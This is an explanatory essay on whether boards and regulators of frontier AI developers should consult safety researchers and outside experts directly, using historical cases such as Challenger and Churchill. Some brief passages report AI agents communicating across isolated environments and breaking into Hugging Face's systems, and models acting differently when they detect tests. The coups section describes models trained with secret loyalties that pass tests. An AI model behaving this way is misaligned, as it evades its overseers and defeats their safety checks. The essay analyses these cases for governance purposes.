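# Should overseers of frontier AI developers speak directly with safety staff and outside experts?

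## Who oversees AI developers and how information reaches them

Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build the most capable general-purpose AI models. Their overseers, who supervise a company without running it, are its board directors and the officials who enforce the laws that apply to it. Overseers rarely test models themselves, and they learn most of what they know about a model's dangers from executives, who often want to launch it. Whether overseers should also speak directly with the researchers who do the testing and with outside specialists depends on how much harm comes from relying on executives and how much would come from going around them.

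### Boards, executives and regulators

A board of directors is a small group with final authority over a company. The directors approve the main policies and appoint the chief executive, whom they can dismiss if they lose confidence. They meet periodically, and most have other jobs. Between meetings, the executives run the company. They hire staff, set budgets and launch dates, and decide what goes into the papers that directors read.

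An AI developer's executives can also sit on the board that oversees them. Shortly before Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and co-founder Daniela Amodei held two of the seven board seats, and the chief executive could break a tied vote, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026). Ordinary shareholders do not choose every director. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, appoints four of the seven, and the founders control the votes for the other three, according to *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). The non-profit OpenAI Foundation appoints and removes every director of OpenAI's commercial company.

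Executives usually make the first decision on whether to release a model, which is the decision that matters most here. At OpenAI, the chief executive, or someone the chief executive names, decides whether a model is safe enough. The Safety and Security Committee, a committee of the Foundation's board, can then halt the release. Zico Kolter, who chairs the committee, testified in court that it had twice formally requested a delay and that its requests for more data had held up other models, as recounted by Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group critical of OpenAI. Few developers have anything comparable. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which compared twelve developers' published safety policies, reported board-level risk oversight at only three, with the chief executive keeping wide discretion at most of the rest.

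A regulator oversees a developer from outside and has the legal power to punish it. Its officials answer to the public and have no say in who runs the company day to day. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, and the company can be penalized under the Californian law for breaching the framework. Officials can also change how a board works. When OpenAI restructured in 2025, California's attorney general obtained a written commitment that the Safety and Security Committee could stop a release even if the model met the company's own safety thresholds.

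### The path of a safety finding

Suppose a researcher is testing an unreleased model and notices that it behaves more cautiously whenever a request looks like a test. If the pattern is real, every reassuring result from the company's tests is in doubt. The researcher sends a team lead a note with examples. The note then goes up the chain of command, in which information and orders pass from each level to the next.

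The team lead receives many such notes, and most come to nothing. The lead may ask for more evidence, file the note or pass it up. A finding can be lost at this point without anyone meaning to hide it. In May 2026 a team at OpenAI noticed AI agents leaving one another messages on an improvised message board, although the agents were working on separate tasks in environments meant to isolate them. The team did not recognise the significance. On 27 June staff linked suspicious agent activity to a test then under way and advised that there was no need to stop it. In July the company disclosed that its agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether the Safety and Security Committee had heard of the earlier warnings.

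This case only partly supports having directors talk to staff. A director who had spoken with that team in May might well have heard about the message board, but probably as a curiosity, because the team itself saw it that way. Direct contact can give overseers information that managers filter out. It helps much less with problems nobody has yet understood, unless the overseer, or an expert the overseer brings along, notices something the staff missed.

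If the lead passes the researcher's note up, its substance goes into a Capabilities Report, where staff compile test results and any noteworthy observations under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*. The framework dates from April 2025, and OpenAI said in August 2026 that it would revise it. Someone has to decide which observations are noteworthy, and could easily leave out an odd pattern that fits none of the planned tests. The report goes to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel. OpenAI's leadership appoints the panel's members and chair. The chair makes any final decision the panel needs, so a divided panel can still send up a single recommendation. The chief executive or a delegate then decides, and may do so without the panel.

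Directors get involved last, after the executives have made their decision. OpenAI's board committee can review and reverse that decision, and can require reports and information from the company's leadership. These powers are strong, but the committee relies on the executives to describe their own decision. A director would have to know that the researcher's original note exists before asking for it.

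Anthropic's path is somewhat more open. In the July 2026 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic commits to having its own experts draft a Risk Report and to seeking criticism from their colleagues. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, approve the report and decide whether to go ahead. They must then promptly share the decision, the report and the internal feedback with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. A critic's objection can therefore reach a director, but normally only after the executives have decided, and Anthropic does not specify whether the director receives the critic's own words or a summary. The one exception is that the board and the trust must approve the report themselves if the case for going ahead rests largely on the argument that Anthropic's models add little to dangers that other developers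 already create.

Softening is harder to spot than omission, because every version of the sentence can be true. Suppose a researcher writes that the company cannot rely on a set of tests. The team lead changes this to say that the model's awareness of being tested may affect some results, and the board paper says only that evaluation methods continue to improve. *The Unequal Professional Dialogue* (Connelly, 2010) retells a military example. General René Cogny, a French battlefield commander, came to doubt the operation he had proposed at Dien Bien Phu. His staff wrote a hard-hitting analysis, but he sent the theatre commander a careful, equivocal memorandum instead. The historian who first told the story, himself a retired general, added that staff officers are usually blunter than their chiefs because the chiefs will take the blame. An overseer who seeks blunt opinions from staff lower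 in the organisation should therefore remember that not all of the bluntness is candour, because those staff don't have to answer for the decision.

Information goes through several steps inside a company before it reaches a regulator. At OpenAI, staff first judge whether an event counts as a safety incident and how severe it is. They then investigate it, analyse whether the law requires a report, and only after that gather information for the authorities. A researcher's doubt about a model's tests may not count as an incident. In that case, officials would learn of it only if the company included it in the report it prepares on each model, or if an employee used a whistleblower law to go to them directly.

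### Four kinds of direct contact

Skip-level access is direct contact between an overseer and staff below the executives who normally report to that overseer. It is meant to let the overseer hear what staff think before their superiors edit it. Outside-expert access is direct contact between an overseer and specialists whom the company neither employs nor manages, in the hope of getting judgment from someone with no stake in the launch. A director or a regulator can seek either kind of access, which makes four cases that fail in different ways.

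A safety researcher who talks with a director knows the facts, but the chief executive controls the researcher's pay and prospects. The director can help dismiss the chief executive, as OpenAI's directors did with Sam Altman in November 2023, four days before he returned. An executive who learns of even a friendly chat may therefore reasonably wonder whether the director is building a case. The researcher may also mistake a director's passing remark for an instruction and start working around a manager. Secrecy makes both problems worse and turns the contact into a back channel, a private line of communication that the people in between don't know about.

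Safety staff depend on an employer that can dismiss them over how they handle information. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) relayed press reports that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers over the alleged mishandling of sensitive information. The allegation may have been fair, but an employer also has a large say in what counts as mishandling, and a researcher deciding how frankly to speak to a director will know this. Anthropic promises to protect staff who report breaches of its safety policy, and to include a board member among the recipients when a report concerns the Responsible Scaling Officer. These commitments help with misconduct, but a researcher who only thinks that the tests are weak has no breach to report.

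A regulator who talks with the same researcher is less likely than a director to undermine management, because an official gives no orders inside the company and nobody is likely to think otherwise. But the researcher has more to fear, because the official can penalise the company. Anything the researcher says may become evidence, and the company's lawyers will want to be in the room. Someone who would speculate freely with a director may well stick to prepared facts with an official. Candour, the main reason for seeking skip-level access, is therefore hardest for regulators to get.

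Outside experts can speak more freely than staff. A university biologist whom a director consults about weapons risks does not need the chief executive's goodwill, and the conversation does not weaken any manager's authority. But the biologist does not know the model, the tests or the results that the company chose not to publish, and usually has to rely on the company for this information. Existing arrangements also tend to route outside opinion through executives' channels. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group may ask for independent expert opinions to consider as evidence, but the company's framework does not require that they go to the board. Anthropic comes closer to real outside-expert access. Its external reviewers must have no financial interest in the company, and they receive the Risk Report with minimal redactions. The Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the choice of reviewer and can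 itself request a review.

Outside experts are the easiest people for a regulator to consult, because it needs no permission from the company, but they have the least direct knowledge of the company. Selective sourcing (hearing only from people who share one view or interest) can also do the most harm here. An outside expert may work for a rival, campaign for a cause or hope for a contract. An official who listens only to such people could penalise a company over something its engineers would have cleared up in one meeting.

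### Why the question comes from relations with generals

A director or official must answer for decisions about a model that the company's own researchers understand better, just as a president or prime minister must answer for the actions of generals who know far more about war. Some overseers do have technical training. Paul Christiano, who joined the Safety and Security Committee in September 2026, had worked at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, according to the OpenAI Foundation. Expertise helps directors ask the right questions, but part-time directors still have not run the tests themselves.

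The traditional American approach to civilian control of the military, which the political scientist Eliot Cohen called the "normal" theory, was a division of labour. As a reviewer in the Claremont Review of Books summarised it, civilians set broad goals, leave military matters to the military, and deal only with the most senior officers. Cohen rejected this theory in *Supreme Command* (2002), a study of four wartime leaders, and called what those leaders did instead an "unequal dialogue". In an unequal dialogue, a civilian leader questions military experts bluntly and continually. Both sides speak candidly, sometimes offensively so, but the politician's authority to make the final decision is never in doubt. Cohen told PBS NewsHour that the leaders in the book did not dictate to their generals but were willing to ask questions about absolutely everything.

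Connelly drew three reasons for the practice from Cohen's book, and each applies to AI to some degree. First, war is political at every level, so military decisions involve judgments that generals have no special standing to make. A release decision likewise involves a judgment about how much risk the public should bear. Second, generals disagree, and someone has to decide between them. The same is true when safety researchers interpret the same test results differently. Third, the most senior officer may have the wrong experience for the current war, just as an executive who was promoted for launching products may know little about deceptive behaviour in models.

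One important difference from the military case is that a president can give an order to any officer, while a single director ordinarily has authority only as part of the board and a regulator is outside the company. An overseer could also conduct an unequal dialogue entirely with the chief executive, asking hard questions without ever meeting a researcher. People who agree that overseers must ask hard questions can therefore still disagree about whom they should question, and there are three main positions.

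One view is that overseers should regularly seek out working-level researchers and outside experts and speak with them directly, because no executive will pass on everything an overseer needs to hear. The opposing view is that overseers should go through executives, question them hard and replace those they cannot trust, because side conversations weaken management and give influence to the people the overseer listens to. A middle view is that overseers should have direct access under fixed rules that everyone knows in advance. These rules would give executives a right of reply, which is the chance to answer what an overseer has heard about them before the overseer acts on it.

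## The case for speaking past executives

Supporters of direct contact mainly argue that bad news gets softened or left out as it moves up any hierarchy, even if everyone in it, including the executives, is honest, and that an overseer who talks only to the top cannot tell how much has been lost. Some add that in AI the executive may be the person the overseer most needs to hear about.

### Leaders who asked further down

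Cohen's unequal dialogue applies even to excellent commanders, because a commander responsible for particular operations sees the war from a narrow angle. It requires leaders to master military detail first. Churchill's rule was that it is always right to probe. Garrity's (2002) review of *Supreme Command*, *It is Always Right to Probe*, advised President George W. Bush to become a pain to his generals.

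Cohen's best example of a leader who also questioned people below the senior commanders is David Ben-Gurion, later Israel's first prime minister. In December 1946 Ben-Gurion took charge of defence for the Jewish Agency, which led the Jewish community in British-ruled Palestine. He knew little about the Haganah, the community's underground militia, and in the spring of 1947 he set aside several weeks for his "seminar". He read the militia's files, questioned junior as well as senior officers, and sought out Jewish veterans of the British Army, who had experience of larger-scale war. Most Haganah leaders were preparing to fight local Arab irregulars. Ben-Gurion concluded that the regular armies of neighbouring states would invade, as they did in May 1948, and that the militia lacked the weapons and organisation to stop them.

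He had already warned of such an invasion before the seminar began. He learned from the officers what state the units and stores were in, and that let him overrule their commanders with some confidence. But his preference for British Army veterans angered the Haganah's own officers, and several senior ones threatened to resign in July 1948, during the war.

Churchill's informants in the 1930s are a more awkward example. He was then a member of Parliament without office, and officials who thought the government complacent about Germany privately gave him figures. They included Ralph Wigram of the Foreign Office, Desmond Morton, who ran an industrial intelligence unit, and Charles Torr Anderson, an air force officer. With their help Churchill disputed the government's claims about German air power. In May 1935 Stanley Baldwin, who had reassured the House of Commons six months earlier, admitted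 that his estimate of future German strength had been completely wrong. The informants had been more candid than ministers. But this back channel relied on people who were already alarmed, and although it was right about the direction of events, Churchill's own figures often overstated German air strength.

Once in office, Churchill could do the same openly. On 21 June 1940 he called R. V. Jones, a 28-year-old physicist in air intelligence, into a meeting of ministers and air marshals to explain his theory that German bombers were following radio beams. Senior scientists doubted it. In his memoir *Most Secret War* (1978), Jones recalled that officials proposed that afternoon to cancel a flight to look for the beams, and he replied that the prime minister had ordered it. The aircraft found the beams that night. Jones got past sceptical superiors by invoking the prime minister against them,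 which is what opponents of skip-level access fear, though it is easier to forgive in this case because he was right.

Cohen did not think contact alone was enough. In his account of Vietnam, as the Claremont Review of Books summarised it, President Johnson and his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, immersed themselves in the wrong details. They never tested the strategy of attrition against what was happening in the field, and never made their subordinates debate professionals who disagreed. In 2003 Cohen wrote that the planning of the Iraq war had followed his model and produced a swift victory, but two years later he was dismayed at how little thought the same leaders had given to the occupation. An overseer can ask many blunt questions and still miss the one that matters, and talking to more people helps only if some of them would have raised it.

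### How bad news shrinks on the way up

In the 1960s the economists Gordon Tullock and Anthony Downs tried to explain why people at the top of large organisations know so little about what happens at the bottom. Tullock compared a hierarchy to a whispering game. *Inside Leviathan*, an Econlib essay on his work, quotes his view that error grows exponentially with the number of people in the chain and the complexity of the message. Downs developed the argument in *Inside Bureaucracy* (1967).

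The simplest argument is that bad news can be lost at each level it passes through. If each of *n* levels passes on a share *k* of the bad news it receives, the share that arrives is *k*ⁿ. At OpenAI a finding goes through roughly four levels before it reaches the board's safety committee: the team lead, the staff who compile the Capabilities Report, the Safety Advisory Group and the chief executive. If each passes on 80 per cent, the committee gets 0.8⁴, or 41 per cent. Even if each passes on 90 per cent, which most people would call conscientious, the committee misses about a third.

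Information can become distorted as it passes from person to person, even when nobody is dishonest. In experiments that the psychologist Frederic Bartlett published in 1932, people copied a drawing from one another in turn, and after eighteen copies an owl had become a cat. Downs thought that self-interest made the distortion worse by pushing the errors in one direction. In *A Theory of Bureaucracy* (1964), he argued that officials whose promotion depends on their superiors shape what they report to them, so those at the top get a picture that is too optimistic and too close to what they already believed.

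Downs meant his theory for organisations whose output has no market price, so he excluded profit-making companies but included some of their departments, such as Chevrolet's public relations office. A safety team fits his definition much better than the AI company around it. Its best work may be a delay that costs money and prevents an accident, without anyone ever knowing the accident was avoided. Econlib notes in its account of Tullock that supervisors who lack a clear measure of performance promote people for flattery, seniority and popularity instead. These criteria don't reward a researcher for bringing bad news.

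The formula is easy to over-interpret. Filtering is part of a manager's job, and some of what managers leave out isn't worth passing on. *k* may also vary. Managers may be more likely to pass on alarming news than vague doubts, and the economists Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz predicted in 1986 that managers would pass on more when they knew someone above would check it, because they could then be less cautious.

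The prediction did badly in one large test. Reitzig and Maciejovsky (2015), in *Corporate hierarchy and vertical information flow inside the firm*, analysed 9,765 assessments of employees' suggestions at a European consumer-goods company. Middle managers decided whether to pass each suggestion to their superiors, and nobody reviewed the ones they judged irrelevant. They passed on about a third. Managers in business units with steeper hierarchies passed on fewer, even after the researchers controlled for the suggestion's length and wording, the unit's size and the manager's traits. However, the company had only three main business units, so its structures varied little, and managers may treat a warning about danger differently from a suggestion about packaging. The study still makes it hard to assume that extra layers correct for one another. Neither it nor, it seems, any other study has measured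 *k* for safety findings.

Downs lists several remedies in *Inside Bureaucracy*. Senior officials can discount what they hear by the known bias of the person telling them, or ask for reports in fixed categories and numbers that are hard to slant. They can cut levels of management or go around some of them. They can also give rival units overlapping jobs and get information from outside the organisation, such as from the press, clients or personal acquaintances. These remedies include both skip-level access and access to outside experts.

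Even a poor second channel can be worth having. Suppose the chain of command delivers 41 per cent of the bad news and conversations with researchers reveal only 30 per cent. If what one channel misses is unrelated to what the other misses, the overseer hears about 59 per cent. But if both miss the same things, because researchers and managers fear the same people or share a blind spot, the overseer gains nothing. Outside experts are more likely than staff to have different blind spots, though they also see less.

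Downs saw drawbacks in all of these methods. Discounting works only if the official guesses the bias correctly. Numbers leave out whatever nobody thought to count, which in a safety test may be the interesting part. Managers whom a superior bypasses have reason to worry about their authority. Downs conceded that bypasses and duplicate channels look inefficient, but defended them because senior officials need some way to check how much distortion the official channels add. One of his "laws" was that any attempt to control one complex organisation tends to generate another. A board that hired staff to interview researchers would soon have a small hierarchy of its own, which would also lose information.

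His defence of bypasses supports fairly modest direct contact. To check the distortion, a director could compare ten researchers' original notes with the board papers that came out of them. This would give a rough idea of how much is lost, without the director having to hear everything or take over any manager's job.

### Why staff keep quiet

The formula covers only news that somebody reports. Frances Milliken, Elizabeth Morrison and Patricia Hewlin interviewed 40 employees for *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence* (2003), and 85 per cent recalled at least one occasion when they had felt unable to raise an important concern with a boss. The most common reason was fear of being seen in a bad light. Some expected to damage a relationship or thought speaking up would change nothing. In a fifth of the cases, employees mentioned the hierarchy itself. The sample was small, and a single occasion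 was enough to count. Reitzig and Maciejovsky also point out that interviews of this kind cannot separate the effect of hierarchy from other explanations.

An overseer can't overcome staff's reluctance to speak up just by going around their immediate bosses, because more senior leaders contribute to it too. For *Speaking Up to Higher-Ups*, Detert and Treviño (2010) interviewed 89 people at a high-tech multinational, in two manufacturing and two research units that differed sharply in how freely staff said they could speak. When employees explained why speaking up seemed risky or futile, they named leaders two to five levels above them nearly as often as their own bosses.

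This finding weakens the simplest case for skip-level access, because a researcher who is wary of a vice-president will not necessarily relax with a director, who is more remote and more powerful. But it also gives overseers a different reason to speak with staff directly. A sympathetic team lead cannot make up for an intimidating executive three levels higher, so an overseer who questions only the executives is relying on people who may be the cause of the silence. Executives who have this effect are unlikely to know it, so asking them whether staff feel free to speak will not reveal much.

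A director's actions after a conversation probably matter more than a promise of confidentiality. Reitzig and Maciejovsky followed their field study with a laboratory experiment, in which participants were far less willing to pass ideas up the hierarchy when they believed their efforts gave them little control over the outcome. Fear of negative feedback played only a minor part. In the interviews, however, fear was the main reason for silence, perhaps because laboratory participants don't risk their careers. In both kinds of study, people stopped speaking up when they thought it was pointless.

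*Voice Flows to and around Leaders* (Detert, Burris and colleagues, 2013) examined what happens after people speak up, using data on 801 employees in 93 units of nine North American credit unions. Units performed better when employees, including those from other units, took problems to the unit's leader. They performed worse when employees took problems to coworkers with little power to change anything. These are correlations from small financial firms, and well-run units may simply attract more useful suggestions. Still, the result is encouraging for contact outside the chain of command, provided the listener can act. A whole board can act, but a single director who cannot persuade the others is closer to the position of those coworkers.

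### The night before Challenger

On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the space shuttle's booster rockets, argued against launching Challenger the next morning. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints between the segments of each booster. Roger Boisjoly and his colleagues feared that cold would stiffen the rings and let hot gas through. The coldest launch so far had been at 53°F, and the engineers had found more soot behind the seals after that flight than after any other. The overnight forecast was well below freezing. In a teleconference with NASA, Thiokol's vice-president for engineering, Robert Lund, recommended against launching below 53°F.

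The NASA managers on the call, who were from the Marshall Space Flight Center, which supervised the boosters, disputed the data. Thiokol asked for a few minutes off the line, and a senior executive, Jerald Mason, told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four Thiokol managers then reversed the recommendation, although the engineers had not changed their minds. Allan McDonald, the company's representative at the launch site, kept objecting.

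Arnold Aldrich, who managed the shuttle programme, and Jesse Moore, who made the final decision to launch, heard none of it. The Marshall managers considered the matter settled at their level. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off and all seven people aboard died. That June, the presidential commission under William Rogers reported that the decision-makers would have been highly unlikely to launch if they had known all the facts. It also criticised Marshall's managers for trying to contain serious problems instead of passing them on.

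This is the strongest case for direct contact. The missing information was specific and written down, and the people who had it could have been reached by telephone. NASA numbered its management levels from four (the contractors) to one (headquarters), and the warning stopped at level three. Even if Moore had questioned the managers immediately below him as bluntly as Cohen would want, he would not have learned of the warning, because Aldrich did not know about it either.

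The commission's report also contains contrary evidence. In August 1985 headquarters received a briefing on O-ring damage that the commission judged detailed enough to require a repair before the next flight, but the shuttles kept flying. The sociologist Diane Vaughan argued in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) that engineers and managers had come to accept the damage after years of successful flights with damaged rings, and that the engineers' evidence about temperature was weak by NASA's usual standards. On her account, Moore might have listened to Boisjoly, looked at the same inconclusive charts and sided with Marshall. But he would at least have known that the people who understood the joint best opposed launching, and he could have asked for a day's delay.

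AI developers may face a worse version of this problem. Boisjoly could point to a temperature and a rubber seal. A researcher who suspects that a model behaves well only when it recognises a test has less concrete evidence, so it would be easier for a manager to sincerely decide that the concern was too uncertain to pass on.

### Warnings from inside AI companies

AI staff have asked for direct access themselves. In June 2024 thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, six of them anonymous, published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that the companies knew far more about the risks than outsiders did and had little obligation to share what they knew. They wrote that ordinary whistleblower protection was not enough because it covers illegal conduct, and the law did not yet regulate many of the dangers. They asked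 for an anonymous way to take concerns to the company's board, to regulators and to an independent organisation with relevant expertise. They also asked companies to stop using agreements that forbid criticism, and not to punish staff who went public after other routes had failed. OpenAI replied that it agreed on the need for rigorous debate and already had an anonymous hotline and a board safety committee.

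Staff can use a hotline to accuse someone of misconduct, but many of the complaints were about more diffuse problems. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who had signed the letter, told Fortune (2024) of a "chilling effect" on staff who tried to publish research on the risks of artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most kinds of work). He said the communications and lobbying staff had gained influence over what was appropriate to publish. If he was right, no single person had done anything reportable. A director could have noticed the pattern by talking to five or six researchers, which was probably the only way to find it.

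Two resignations in the autumn of 2026 revived the argument. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic on 8 September after three years of research there and at OpenAI (Huamani, 2026). He accused AI companies of racing to build self-improving superintelligence and of "gambling with our lives" (Nolan, 2026). He gave up his equity in order to leave, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), so he spoke out at a financial cost. His most relevant claim for overseers, made in a post quoted in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), was that many executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding words for the press and express fear in private.

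Anthropic's head of alignment science, Evan Hubinger, publicly replied that Coxon was correct. According to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter that month, Hubinger put the risk of human extinction within a decade above 10 per cent but still judged current models to be low-risk. He stayed at the company. The two men seem to have agreed about much of the danger but differed about what to do.

David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also resigned by early October and called the company's culture broken. OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when needed, according to Digital Market Reports (2026).

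These departures could mean that staff had no way to reach the board, or that the board knew their views and decided otherwise. Better access would not help a researcher whom the directors had already heard and overruled. Good evidence that staff lacked access would be a specific concern that the researcher raised inside the company and that directors later said they had never received. No such evidence has become public in either case.

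Coxon's case looks mostly like disagreement. He objected to the race itself, which every Anthropic director must have known about, and he described models' awareness of tests as "just a daily fact" of the work. He also said that industry leaders were on record about the possibility of extinction. But directors might not have heard how leaders talk about the risks in private. If an executive tells the board that a risk is "being managed" but tells a colleague over lunch that it is terrifying, the board gets a much weaker warning than researchers, who hear the private version.

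Robinson's case is harder to interpret. He had helped write the company's official account of its safety, so an overseer would especially want to know that he thought the culture was broken. Such a judgment can easily be lost or softened as it passes up through management, because it doesn't belong in a test report and every manager along the way has a reason to take it personally. OpenAI's reply may also be accurate, since a company can tighten its controls while the people who run them lose faith in the company. It is not publicly known whether OpenAI's directors had heard Robinson's view before he left.

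Other departures are also mixed evidence. Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's team on controlling future superhuman AI, said when he left in May 2024 that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and that he had disagreed with the leadership for some time. OpenAI dissolved his team that month. The Next Web counts two more safety-related teams that ended later, one in October 2024 and one in February 2026. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) reports that the heads of safety systems and of ethics also left in the summer of 2026, along with a former leader of AI safety teams. People leave companies for many reasons, and these exits do not establish that anyone suppressed a finding. But a director who relied on one trusted safety executive would have had to find a new one repeatedly, and each successor would have needed time to learn what the last one knew.

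Resignations also give a skewed sample of opinion. People who quit publicly tend to hold the strongest views, while colleagues who think the risks are tolerable have no reason to say so. Downs called officials devoted to one narrow cause "zealots", and his example was Billy Mitchell, the American officer who campaigned for military aircraft in the 1920s. Mitchell was insubordinate and his superiors found him unbearable, but he was largely right about aircraft. An overseer who waits for safety staff to come forward will hear from a fair number of zealots and should listen to them, but should also choose some researchers at random and ask what they think.

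### When the executive is the danger

The argument so far has assumed that executives mean well. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar dropped this assumption in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from the research organisation Forethought on how a small group could use AI to seize power. Anyone who wants to take over a country today needs the cooperation of many people, such as soldiers and officials, and some of them will refuse. *AI-Enabled Coups* argues that sufficiently capable AI could do the work of those people and remove this check. The report's possible culprits include the leaders of AI developers, as well as heads of state and military officers.

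An AI developer's chief executive might direct staff, or AI systems doing their work, to train a model that behaves normally in tests but serves the executive's interests when it matters. Governments and armies might then adopt the model without knowing about its secret loyalty. A leader might also restrict the most powerful systems to a small group inside the company, so that nobody else knew what those systems could do.

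If this is the danger, overseers cannot deal with it by questioning the executive more skilfully. A chief executive who passes on no bad news keeps all of it from reaching them through the company's hierarchy, however reliably the other levels report it. Granting the executive a right of reply too early would do harm, because it would reveal what the overseer had found and perhaps who had found it. OpenAI's directors had a far milder reason to look beyond their chief executive in 2023, when they came to doubt his candour.

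Speaking directly with staff would help only while enough of them still knew what was going on. An executive with a secret project can keep it from most of the safety staff. As AI systems do more of the research, fewer employees need to know about such a project, so overseers could run out of human sources at about the time the danger became serious. By then an overseer would need outside specialists with the access and skill to examine the models for hidden loyalties, as well as records of who gave the systems which instructions. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar therefore emphasize audits, rules that bind even a company's leaders, and making sure that several parties know what the most capable systems can do.

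Nobody has documented an attempt of this kind at an AI company, and an overseer who treated every chief executive as a plotter would soon make the company unmanageable. The scenario matters mainly for deciding when to start talking to researchers. A director who waits to contact them until they suspect the chief executive will be approaching strangers who have good reason to be frightened, and the request may reveal the suspicion. Regular conversations that began earlier would not reveal it.

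## The case for going through executives

People who think overseers should go through executives want one person to answer for the safety of an AI developer's models. They doubt that anyone can do so while directors deal separately with the staff. If a board cannot trust its chief executive, it can appoint another one, and they see private conversations with staff as mostly a way to put off that decision.

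### Huntington's bargain

Samuel Huntington, an American political scientist, gave this view its best-known form in *The Soldier and the State* (1957). He asked how a democracy can control its armed forces without making them worse at fighting. His answer, "objective civilian control", was the division of labour that Cohen later rejected. Risa Brooks, in *Paradoxes of Professionalism* (2020), calls the resulting exchanges transactional. The leader states the goals, the officers reply with military options, and neither side helps with the other's part.

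Huntington thought this protected civilians too. The Ashbrook Center's *Democracy at Arms* (2007) describes a bargain in which officers get autonomy and in return stay out of politics and obey whoever legitimately holds office. Leaders who meddle in military matters break the bargain, and on Huntington's account their officers become less professional and therefore harder to control.

Huntington also worried about officers who can turn to more than one superior. He had argued in *Civilian Control and the Constitution* (1956) that the American Constitution obstructs civilian control because it splits authority over the forces between the president and Congress. A general who loses an argument with one can try the other. A researcher who can go over a manager's head to a director is in a similar position.

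An AI developer could divide the work in Huntington's way. The board would decide how much risk to accept and how strong the evidence must be before a release. The executives and their staff would choose the tests and safeguards. If a model then caused harm, the directors could find out whether they were to blame for setting the limit too loosely or the executives were to blame for failing to keep to it.

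Critics doubt that anyone can separate ends from means so neatly. Brooks cites General Stanley McChrystal, the American commander in Afghanistan, who pressed President Obama for many more troops in 2009. Military leaders seem to have underplayed the political obstacles to the campaign they wanted. Ten years later, McChrystal said that as a "technician" he had needed the troops to meet his objectives. A safety executive with the same idea of the job could truthfully report that a model had passed every agreed test without mentioning that the tests could not settle whether it was safe.

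Another problem is that goals and options depend on each other. The Strategy Bridge's *Improving Advice and Earning Autonomy* (2017) describes a dispute in which civilians want to see options before they commit to a goal, while officers want a goal before they draw up options. A board can hardly set a limit on deceptive behaviour in models without first learning what the tests can detect. It could learn this from the chief executive, but only in a long, fairly technical conversation, which already goes beyond stating goals and waiting for results.

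Autonomy can also go further than Huntington intended. According to the Ashbrook Center (2007), many officers concluded from his book that they had a right to insist that civilians follow their advice. Executives who say directors should "trust the process" may be asking for much the same thing.

### What professionals owe in return

Defenders of autonomy think it comes with obligations. NDU Press (2015) argues that military officers need discretion because no set of routines can replace their judgment, but also that a true profession polices itself. The Strategy Bridge article adds that officers must keep earning their autonomy through character and competence.

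Connelly, a historian and former officer, accepts Cohen's unequal dialogue and wants more of it inside the armed forces, but he objects to some of the ways leaders conduct it. He says professionals owe their superiors candour and a fair account of opposing arguments. They must answer for the quality of their advice, even if they are only staff officers or retired. They must also be willing to say that the goal itself is wrong, which goes against most of their training.

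Connelly illustrates how hard this is with Colin Powell, a former general who was secretary of state before the invasion of Iraq. Powell later described spending two and a half hours trying to talk President Bush out of invading. In the journalist Bob Woodward's account, Powell never said "Don't do it", and Bush thought they were discussing tactics, even though he was hearing directly from one of his most senior advisers. An overseer who relies on executives should therefore ask them outright whether they would release the model if the decision were theirs alone.

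In return, professionals may expect trust, some discretion and a hearing before the decision. Hooker (2003), in *Soldiers of the State*, describes how the American service chiefs under President Clinton argued with conviction over the size of the forces and over missions they opposed, lost those arguments, and then worked hard to carry out the decisions. A board can reasonably ask for the same loyalty from an executive who has had a fair hearing. An executive will probably be less loyal after discovering that the board made up its mind by talking to someone three levels down.

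Connelly also retells a complaint from the Pentagon. Richard Armitage, a senior official there, had invited planners from the Joint Staff, which works for the heads of the armed services, to his working groups. Their former chief objected that these officers could not speak for the heads of the services, who had not yet considered the question. A regulator who meets a researcher could likewise mistake one employee's opinion for the company's position. The simplest remedy is to record whose opinion it is. Connelly wants most of the dialogue on the record anyway, and he is just as critical of commanders who tried to restrict access during the Iraq debate of 2006 and 2007. He objects to back channels mainly because they leave no record and exclude people who should have been heard.

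### Governing and managing

The corporate equivalent of Huntington's bargain is the rule that boards govern and executives manage. John Carver, an American adviser to boards, worked out a strict version in *Boards That Make a Difference* (1990). Under his rules, the board speaks with one voice, gives instructions only to the chief executive and evaluates no other employee. It lists what the chief executive may not do and otherwise leaves the choice of methods to them.

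The main reason for going through executives is to keep it clear who is responsible for safety decisions. Suppose a director persuades the safety team to replace one test with another, and the released model then fails in a way that the abandoned test would have caught. The chief executive can fairly say that the director made that choice, so the board cannot easily judge how well the chief executive did the job of preventing such failures.

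This is a good argument against directors giving instructions, but a weaker one against their asking questions. Carver himself let boards check compliance by reading the chief executive's reports, inspecting things directly, or hiring outsiders to inspect them. A director can read a researcher's test results and raise them with the chief executive without managing anything.

### How contact could weaken managers

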